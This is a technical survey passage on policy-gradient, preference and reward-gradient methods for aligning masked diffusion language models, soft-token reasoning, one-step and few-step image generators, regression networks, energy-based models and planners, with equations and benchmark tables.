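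The inequality assumes that the sampler picks positions at random, but practical samplers pick the positions where the network is most confident. A sampler that always filled in "York" first would produce the answer with probability 0.38, which is below the supposed lower bound. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as another case of the mismatch between training and inference probabilities.

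Even with the right sampler, lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a bad answer becomes less likely, a weakness that ELBO surrogates for images share. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, therefore use a two-sided bound. Training raises the ELBO of answers with above-average rewards and lowers an upper bound for the others. Apart from a constant, the upper bound is

(1/β) Σ_i log E[ (1/t) m_i p_θ(x_i | x_t)^β ], with β ≥ 1

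where m_i is 1 if position i is masked and 0 otherwise. Because the logarithm comes after the average, the gradient depends most on the maskings in which the network was confident of the token. A few random maskings give a poor estimate of this average, so the best version mixes the upper bound equally with the ELBO. The mixture is no longer guaranteed to be a bound on either side.

The SPG paper trains LLaDA with all three estimates. The table shows percentage accuracy for answers of 256 tokens. MATH500 contains competition problems, and the Sudoku puzzles are four by four.

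| Estimate | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| One pass (diffu-GRPO) | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| ELBO (UniGRPO) | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| Two-sided mixture (SPG) | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The ranking matches the quality of the estimates, but the upper bound explains only part of SPG's lead. On Countdown, UniGRPO solved 48.2 per cent of the problems, SPG with the ELBO alone solved 67.1 per cent, and full SPG solved 69.9 per cent, on average over three answer lengths. On GSM8K, the upper bound accounted for a larger share of the lead, 2.2 of the 3.1 points.

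Much of the remaining difference on Countdown probably comes from how SPG masks the text. It leaves earlier blocks visible, hides later ones, and masks random positions only in the block between them, so the network's input resembles the partial text that the sampler produces. With fully random masks, Countdown accuracy fell from 69.9 to 62.8 per cent. Image models also learned best when training used the sampler's noise levels. The comparison with UniGRPO somewhat favours SPG, since SPG's developers wrote their own version of UniGRPO and chose β by test accuracy.

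### Dropping the likelihood, or averaging over orders

Tang and colleagues avoid the likelihood altogether, much as DiffusionNFT does for images. Their method, GDSD, masks parts of a finished answer and trains the network by regression. Leaving out the link to a reference model, the target for the log-probability of the masked tokens is

log p_old(x | x_t) + ψA

where A is the answer's advantage and ψ sets the size of the change. A normalizing constant would make the probabilities add up to one, but the method removes it by centring the network's log-probabilities. GDSD beat earlier ELBO-based methods by up to 19.6 percentage points on planning tasks with Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. With LLaDA the gains were 0.6 to 5 points.

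*FEROM* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the likelihood and averages over the orders that could have produced the answer. In the two-word example, "New" came first with probability 0.225/0.415, or 54 per cent. Weighting the gradients of the two orders by 54 and 46 per cent gives the exact gradient of the answer's log-probability. Su and colleagues prove that this average never has more variance than the gradient of a single sampled order.

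For longer texts, FEROM follows only the more probable orders, within a fixed number of network evaluations. Among methods that use similarly few evaluations, it ranked first on MATH500 and the programming test HumanEval, and second on GSM8K. Removing the randomness of the order seems to help only a little so far.

Preference training also works for these models. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) trained LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs with VRPO, a version of DPO that uses ELBO estimates as log-probabilities. By default, VRPO averages each estimate over eight random maskings, which takes about eight times the compute of using one but less than 0.5 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that VRPO applies the same random maskings to the trained model and the reference model so that part of the error cancels.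 *V-GRPO* uses the same noise for different pictures for the same reason.

In the SPG team's tests, LLaDA 1.5 scored 3.3 points higher than the original model on GSM8K and about the same on MATH500. It was trained on general preferences, while the models in the table were trained on the tested tasks, so these results don't show that preference pairs work worse.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

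Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and drawing each token discards the alternatives to it. Coconut, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta, avoids this by feeding the network's last hidden vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. The model then writes the answer in ordinary tokens.

Such a step is deterministic, so eight attempts at one problem share the same reasoning and differ only in the tokens of their answers. GRPO can still compare the answers, and backpropagation can carry the resulting gradient into the reasoning vectors, but no attempt contains a different line of reasoning that could earn a higher reward. The limit is stricter than for an ODE image sampler, which starts from random noise.

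Butt and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, add the missing randomness. Their model feeds back a soft token, the average of all the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as input) weighted by their probabilities:

s = Σ_k p_k e_k

During training, the program adds noise to this vector, s. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the log-density of the noisy vector y is −‖y − s‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, the same formula as for a denoising step in Flow-GRPO. Policy gradients can then make individual reasoning steps more or less likely. Butt and colleagues trained chains of hundreds of these steps. Earlier methods had to imitate written reasoning, and their computational demands limited them to a few continuous steps.

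*SofT-GRPO* (2025) adds the noise before mixing the tokens. It gives each token a score

z_k = log p_k + γ_k

where γ_k is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Gumbel noise has the useful property that picking the token with the highest score is the same as drawing a token with the original probabilities. SofT-GRPO instead applies a softmax to z/τ and uses the results as the weights of a soft token. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the mixture approaches a single drawn token, so ordinary sampling is a special case.

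The method treats the scores as the action. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same construction, writes out their density. It simplifies to

log P_θ(z) = Σ_k ( log p_k − z_k − p_k e^(−z_k) )

The program stores the scores and recomputes only the probabilities p_k after an update, which gives an exact likelihood ratio. The derivative of this expression with respect to log p_k is 1 − e^(−γ_k), which is positive when the noise was positive. A high reward therefore raises the probability of the tokens that the noise favoured.

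Mixing tokens gives a noisier gradient than drawing one. With V tokens to mix, the expected squared length of the log-density's gradient with respect to the logits is V(1 + Σ p_k²) − 2. For an ordinary drawn token it is 1 − Σ p_k². With the three-option policy the two values are 2.14 and 0.62, but with noise on a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the value for mixing would exceed 100,000. Most of that comes from tokens too improbable to affect the mixture, so mixing fewer tokens should help. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) applies the SofT-GRPO objective to a smaller latent vocabulary.

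### Accuracy and diversity

Butt and colleagues found that training with soft tokens matched ordinary training when the model had one attempt at each problem. Soft-token training did better when one success in 32 attempts was enough, which suggests more varied reasoning. SofT-GRPO shows the same pattern compared with ordinary GRPO, with almost no difference on single attempts.

Soft reasoning was not shorter, although each vector can hold more information than a token. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used an average of 6,517 tokens after SofT-GRPO and 5,298 after ordinary GRPO.

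In Butt and colleagues' comparisons, models did best when trained with soft tokens and then run with ordinary ones. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly to improve exploration in training. Image developers also remove the training noise before deployment, but they return to a deterministic sampler, while these language models return to ordinary token sampling, which policy gradients could have trained directly. So far, soft tokens look more useful for exploration than as a replacement for written reasoning.

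### The missing reward gradient

Most remedies for image models have a counterpart for these text models. Methods for latent reasoning add noise, and methods for masked diffusion use the denoising loss and preference pairs. Evolution strategies already work on ordinary language models and would not need a likelihood for these models either.

None of these text methods differentiates the reward through the sampler, because the answer consists of discrete tokens, which can't change gradually. Soft tokens make the reasoning continuous but not the answer, so their developers have to add randomness even though the deterministic steps are easy to differentiate.

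## One-step generators and systems that do not sample

A latent-reasoning model still draws the tokens of its answer at random. Other systems lack one or both of the things a policy gradient needs, which are varied outputs and a way to compute their probabilities. A one-step generator maps random noise to a finished picture in a single network evaluation, so its outputs vary, but there is usually no practical formula for their probability. A network that forecasts electricity demand lacks both, because it always gives the same forecast for the same data. People often call both systems deterministic, even though the generator's pictures change with the noise.

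### Why fewer steps make the problem harder

Write the one-step generator as x = g_θ(z), where z is the noise. If z has as many numbers as the picture and g_θ is invertible, the picture's density is

log p_θ(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂g_θ/∂z|

For an image representation with 50,000 numbers, the matrix ∂g_θ/∂z has 2.5 billion entries, and training would have to differentiate its determinant with respect to θ. If the generator starts from fewer random numbers than the picture contains, its pictures fill only a thin surface in the space of all pictures and have no ordinary density. An update moves that surface, so the generator can no longer produce most of its old pictures. This applies to many adversarial generators, which are trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their pictures from real ones.

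A developer could add Gaussian noise to the finished picture, which would give an exact likelihood. But the noise would only make the picture grainy, and would be very unlikely to change its content, such as the number of giraffes. A one-step generator lacks the later steps that a multi-step sampler uses to turn early noise into coherent differences like these.

A four-step sampler does have later steps, but it must add noise in large amounts, so Flow-GRPO's step leaves more noise in the finished picture. Many fast generators are also flow maps, networks that jump directly from one noise level to another instead of predicting a velocity. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) prove in *Flow-Map GRPO* that a noisy process over the long interval of such a jump need not end in a Gaussian distribution. For example, early noise might place a dog to the left or the right of a cat, and a single Gaussian can't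 describe two separate clusters of results.

One experiment compared two ways of adding randomness during reinforcement learning to a MeanFlow generator, a type of flow map, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The measure was Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated pictures match real ones more closely. FID was 25.4 before reinforcement learning. Training with noise simply added after each jump raised it to 70.1, while training with a corrected random step lowered it to 16.7.

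### Adding noise back to a clean picture

One way to get a correct random step comes from consistency models, which map a picture at any noise level straight to a clean one. To improve quality, their sampler can add noise back to the clean picture and apply the network again. With straight paths, the noisy picture at level t' is

x_(t') = (1 − t') f_θ(x_t) + t' ε

where f_θ(x_t) is the clean picture from the network. This is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. It has the same form as a CPS step that replaces all the old noise, but without the bias that comes from CPS's averaged clean picture. An ideal consistency model outputs one actual picture from the right distribution, so adding noise back gives exactly the right marginal.

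Oertell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Consistency Models*, used this step as the policy in a DDPO-style algorithm. Their model took 8 steps on most tasks. On three of four tasks, it learned more than DDPO from the same number of reward evaluations, and on aesthetic quality it matched DDPO's results 17 times as fast. They used no KL penalty, and some of the trained model's animal pictures had nearly identical backgrounds. They also tried a deterministic policy gradient and found it unstable.

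Li and colleagues apply the same step to sCM, a newer kind of consistency model. For MeanFlow, they move the result of each jump slightly further towards the clean end, then add just enough noise to return, much as FDFO's sampler does. They trained models derived from FLUX, using five steps. Text accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.89 for sCM and from 0.35 to 0.85 for MeanFlow. GenEval scores rose from 0.45 to 0.80 for sCM and from 0.50 to 0.85 for MeanFlow, but GenEval training lowered MeanFlow's DeQA score for image quality from 4.17 to 3.21. Each result comes from a single training run.

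Both methods leave the last step out of the likelihood because it adds no noise. A one-step generator has only that step, so nothing is left in the likelihood to train. A consistency model can avoid this problem by training with several steps and running with one. The mean of its first random step is (1 − t') f_θ(x_1), where f_θ(x_1) is the image the model would generate in one step. Training the first of several steps therefore also trains the one-step generator.

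### MeanFlowNFT and the average velocity

Methods based on the denoising loss need neither a likelihood nor a noisy sampler, which should suit fast generators. However, DiffusionNFT assumes that the network predicts the velocity at one instant, whereas a MeanFlow network predicts the average velocity between two noise levels s and t:

u(x_t, s, t) = (1/(t − s)) ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, with τ from s to t

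The integral follows the ODE path through x_t, so a single jump covers the whole interval:

x_s = x_t − (t − s) u(x_t, s, t)

Suppose a picture is a single number x, its velocity is v = x, and it starts at x = 1 when t = 1. The exact path ends at e^−1, or about 0.368, when t = 0. One ordinary ODE step would use the initial velocity of 1 and land on 0. One step using the average velocity over the path, about 0.632, would land on 0.368.

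Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MeanFlowNFT*, show why DiffusionNFT's loss doesn't transfer directly. The loss relies on the old velocity being a weighted average of a good and a bad velocity. This holds at a single instant, because the velocity there is an average over all the pictures and noise that could have produced x_t. It doesn't hold for an average along a path. If a developer puts u in place of v anyway, the best output becomes

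u_old + (2/β) Δ + ((2α − 1)/β)(v_old − u_old)

Δ is the direction of improvement, and the last term is an error. Suppose every picture that could have produced x_t has r = 0.9. Because the rewards are equal, there is no reason to change anything, so Δ = 0. But α = 0.9, and with β = 0.1 the error is eight times the difference between the two velocities.

MeanFlowNFT avoids the error with an identity that links the two kinds of velocity:

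v(x_t, t) = u(x_t, s, t) + (t − s) du/dt

where du/dt is the rate at which the average velocity changes as x_t moves along its path. In the example it is 0.368, and 0.632 + 0.368 gives the correct instantaneous velocity of 1. The method therefore converts the network's output to

V_θ = u_θ(x_t, s, t) + (t − s) d

and uses V_θ in DiffusionNFT's loss. Here d is an estimate of du/dt. The program computes it by running the old network at a slightly higher and a slightly lower noise level and dividing the change in output by the change in level.

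The old and new predictions share the same derivative d, so V_θ − V_old equals u_θ − u_old. When each prediction used its own derivative, training collapsed. Huang and colleagues prove that the average-velocity network reaches DiffusionNFT's improved policy in an ideal setting. However, the network in the proof uses its own derivative, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the working version, which shares d.

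They tested the method on a MeanFlow version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore as rewards. The last row of the table gives the results for the ordinary model after DiffusionNFT training.

| Model | Steps | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow before training | 4 | 22.48 | 0.297 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| MeanFlow, plain DiffusionNFT | 4 | 23.09 | 0.292 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
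| MeanFlow, MeanFlowNFT | 4 | 23.50 | 0.327 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary model, DiffusionNFT | 40 | 23.64 | 0.324 | 1.41 | 0.91 |

With a tenth as many steps as the ordinary model, MeanFlowNFT came close to it or beat it on every measure except text. Plain DiffusionNFT also helped, but its training was unstable. Li and colleagues found that it helped less on their MeanFlow model, raising text accuracy only from 0.349 to 0.358.

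On a video model, four-step MeanFlowNFT raised the VBench score from 83.7 to 84.3, above the 82.6 of a 50-step model trained with another reinforcement learning method. The match to the prompt worsened very slightly. Huang and colleagues trained the image model on pictures made in four steps and tested it with 2 to 32 steps. The loss would be the same for pictures made in one step, since it needs only the finished picture and fresh noise.

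### Reward gradients for fast generators

Differentiating the reward is easier with a one-step generator than with a long sampler, because the derivative passes through the network only once. *Diff-Instruct++* (Luo, 2024) trained a one-step text-to-image generator to maximize a human preference reward with an integral KL penalty. The generator scored 1.24 on ImageReward and 28.48 on HPSv2. Its HPSv2 score was higher than those of several open models, including the much slower Stable Diffusion XL.

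The penalty works without a likelihood. Adding noise to a generator's pictures gives them a density at every noise level, even if the clean pictures have none. At one noise level, the gradient of the KL divergence is

E[ (∂x_t/∂θ)ᵀ ( s_gen(x_t) − s_ref(x_t) ) ]

where s_gen and s_ref are the scores, ∇log p_t, of the generator's noisy pictures and of the reference model's. A pretrained diffusion model supplies s_ref. A second diffusion model, which keeps training on the generator's latest pictures, supplies s_gen. The integral KL adds up the divergences over all noise levels.

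*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of penalty and also removes the need for a differentiable reward. It trains another diffusion model as a surrogate reward, using groups of good and bad pictures as in DGPO, and the generator follows the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate acts as the critic in a deterministic policy gradient and keeps learning as the generator changes. Freezing the surrogate slowed learning and worsened the final result.

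A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that needs four network evaluations improved from 0.61 to 0.92 on GenEval. The original model scored 0.63 with 80 evaluations. In a separate run, text accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.95. Image quality did not fall in either case. Luo and colleagues found that deterministic sampling worked better than noisy sampling. With no later noise, each partly denoised picture leads to exactly one finished picture, so its reward is exact. When they instead added DGPO's loss directly to the generator's training, the pictures became blurry.

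### Preference pairs for distilled generators

Many fast generators come from distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a slower teacher. *Tuning Timestep-Distilled Diffusion Model Using Pairwise Sample Optimization* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning a distilled model with the ordinary denoising loss blurs its pictures. This loss pulls the model towards the average of many possible pictures, whereas the student has learned to produce a single sharp one.

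Pairwise sample optimization (PSO) uses a DPO loss to make one picture in each pair more likely relative to the other. The offline version takes existing pairs and replaces likelihoods with denoising errors, as Diffusion-DPO does. The online version generates new pairs and uses the Gaussian steps created by adding noise back, leaving out the last one. The table shows results on test prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human preferences. The online version also uses PickScore to label its pairs, so ImageReward is the fairer test.

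| Model | Steps | PickScore before | PickScore, offline | PickScore, online | ImageReward before | ImageReward, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 22.35 | 22.46 | 22.73 | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 4 | 22.22 | 22.40 | 22.71 | 0.930 | 0.988 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 1 | 22.29 | 22.40 | 22.62 | 0.883 | 0.911 |

SDXL-Turbo is an adversarially distilled generator. Miao and colleagues trained it with four steps, but it also improved when they ran it with one, as expected from the argument about the first random step. The online PickScore gain was 0.33 with one step and 0.49 with four.

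A developer can also align the slow model, or teacher, before distilling it. For SDXL-DMD2, distillation takes about 3,840 GPU-hours, and a developer would have to repeat it after every change to the teacher. Miao and colleagues tried to avoid this by adding the published distillation weights to a preference-trained teacher, but PickScore fell from 22.35 to 22.20. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes a full distillation from a model trained with Diffusion-DPO. People preferred the resulting generator's one-step images to those from a generator without preference training 56 per cent of the time.

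Preference training can also happen during distillation. *Flash-DMD* (2025) draws several continuations of the same very noisy image and uses a reward model to pick the best and the worst. It trains on this pair together with the distillation loss, and the distillation loss keeps training stable. In *Diffusion Distillation With Direct Preference Optimization For Efficient 3D LiDAR Scene Completion* (2025), a one-step student that fills in missing parts of laser scans generates its own preference pairs at every update. Two helper diffusion models, one trained on the winners and one on the losers, guide the student.

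### Regression networks

A system with no random input gives one answer per input. This does not limit the reward it can reach, because the average reward of random answers is never higher than the reward of the best single answer. The difficulty is finding out which way to change the answer to increase the reward.

A regression network computes its answer as y = f_θ(x). Its action is the whole answer, such as a forecast of electricity demand for each of the next 24 hours. Adding Gaussian noise to the answer gives an exact likelihood, but the policy is useful only if the noise produces alternatives worth comparing. It does for a robot arm, because slightly different forces produce slightly different movements. In a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph, independent noise at each pixel only roughens the surfaces. Noise that shifts whole objects would give better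 exploration and could still have a Gaussian density.

Regression networks can often be trained more simply, on the correct answers. Once the day is over, for example, the grid operator knows the actual demand for all 24 hours. Training the network to predict those 24 numbers uses far more information than a single reward and needs no exploration. A reward is more useful when people can judge the consequences of an answer but can't supply the right one. If the reward is a differentiable formula, such as the cost of running power stations according to the forecast, its gradient can pass straight into the network.

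### Models that search for the lowest energy

An energy-based model assigns a number, E_θ(x, y), to each candidate answer y, and a program searches for the answer with the lowest energy. The action is again the answer. The energies also define a natural stochastic policy,

p_θ(y | x) = exp(−E_θ(x, y)/T) / Z

where the temperature T controls the randomness. Computing the constant Z is usually impractical, but GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so Z cancels from the first update on a batch:

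Σ A_i ∇log p_θ(y_i | x) = −(1/T) Σ A_i ∇E_θ(x, y_i)

Sampling is harder because a noisy search can stay near one low-energy answer for a long time. The normalizing constant Z also reappears in the likelihood ratio when a program reuses a batch.

Preference pairs suit these models especially well. With T = 1, DPO's margin is

M = ( E_ref(y_w) − E_θ(y_w) ) − ( E_ref(y_l) − E_θ(y_l) )

This is exact, whereas Diffusion-DPO needs several approximations. But improving a ranking doesn't always change the output. Suppose answers A, B and C have energies of 2, 3 and 1, so the program returns C. If training on the preference for A over B changes their energies to 1.5 and 3.5, the program still returns C. The pairs therefore need to include the answers the search currently finds.

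A reward gradient needs the derivative of the lowest-energy answer, ŷ. The slope of the energy is zero there, and differentiating this condition gives

∂ŷ/∂θ = −(∂²E/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂²E/∂y∂θ

For E = (y − θ)² + y², the minimum is at y = θ/2, and the formula correctly gives its derivative with respect to θ as −(1/4)(−2) = 1/2. The formula fails when a small change in θ makes a distant value of y the new minimum, because the output then jumps. Perturbing the weights avoids this problem by comparing outputs on both sides of the jump.

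### Planners in a learned representation

Some robot planners turn a camera image into a vector, use a network to predict how each movement would change that vector, and search for movements whose predicted result is closest to a goal. The action is the robot's movement, not the internal vector. Adding noise to the movement gives a meaningful stochastic policy, but its gradient has to pass through the search.

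A planner that scores a fixed list of candidate plans is easier to make stochastic, since it can draw a plan from a softmax over their negative costs. With costs of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Unlike in Neighbor GRPO, the planner would sample from this softmax, so likelihood ratios would have their usual meaning.

The observed result of each movement also provides supervised training data for the prediction network. This makes the predictions more accurate but does not correct the goal. If the cost function has no penalty for spilling coffee, a planner with better predictions may still spill it. A developer can add that penalty without training the network, but only if the vector encodes whether the coffee spilled. Otherwise the representation has to change too.

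### The options and what they need

The table compares each type of system against the five answers. The entries for regression networks, energy-based models and planners follow from their equations, so they show what is possible but not how well it would work at scale.

| System | Stochastic sampling | Denoising loss | Reward gradient | Preference pairs | Perturb and compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
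| Many-step flow model | noise at some steps | works as it is | differentiable reward, shortened chain | stand-in for the likelihood | starting noise, path or weights |
| Few-step generator | noise added back between steps | adaptation to the network's output | differentiable or surrogate reward | random steps or a stand-in | starting noise or weights |
| Purely one-step generator | no useful random step | often unavailable | differentiable or surrogate reward | helper models | starting noise or weights |
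| Regression network | useful noise in the answer | ordinary regression towards better answers | differentiable or surrogate reward | Gaussian around the answer | answer or weights |
| Energy-based model | sampling at a temperature | none in general | derivative of the minimum | exact energy differences | candidate answers or weights |
| Planner | random choice of plan | prediction loss, which leaves the goal unchanged | derivatives through the search and predictions | probabilities for plans | movements or weights |

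### What is lost without a policy gradient

Every row of the table has at least one option that doesn't require the system to be a stochastic policy, so the constraint rules out one way of estimating a gradient but doesn't prevent alignment. But the alternatives can need far more trials, or feedback that is harder to get.

If the reward is linear in a forecast's 24 numbers, a reward gradient gives the right direction after one trial. With noise added to the forecast instead, and a perfect baseline, it takes about 25 trials to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient itself. With noise added to the weights of a 10-million-parameter network, the same formula gives about 10 million trials. Pretrained language models need far fewer, but other systems may not have such a favourably shaped reward.

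Needing many trials is a serious obstacle when people provide the reward. Evolution strategies with 30 copies, 100 updates and 100 prompts per copy would need 300,000 judgments. At the pace of the FDFO experiment, about 4.5 seconds per comparison, these would take about 375 hours.

A differentiable surrogate can stand in for a reward that has no gradient. TDM-R1 used one to bring a four-step generator close to Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95. But a surrogate can learn which changes help only from different answers to the same input. A generator produces these from different starting noise. A regression network gives only one answer per input, so its developer must add variation, collect corrections or know the formula for the reward. A system can therefore be trained without a density, but it still needs either varied answers or feedback that shows how to change its answer.

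A system that gives one answer per input also can't match a target distribution. If the target assigns two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, the system still gives the same one every time. The usual KL penalty becomes infinite, as it does for an ODE path, but a squared distance from the original answer can replace it.
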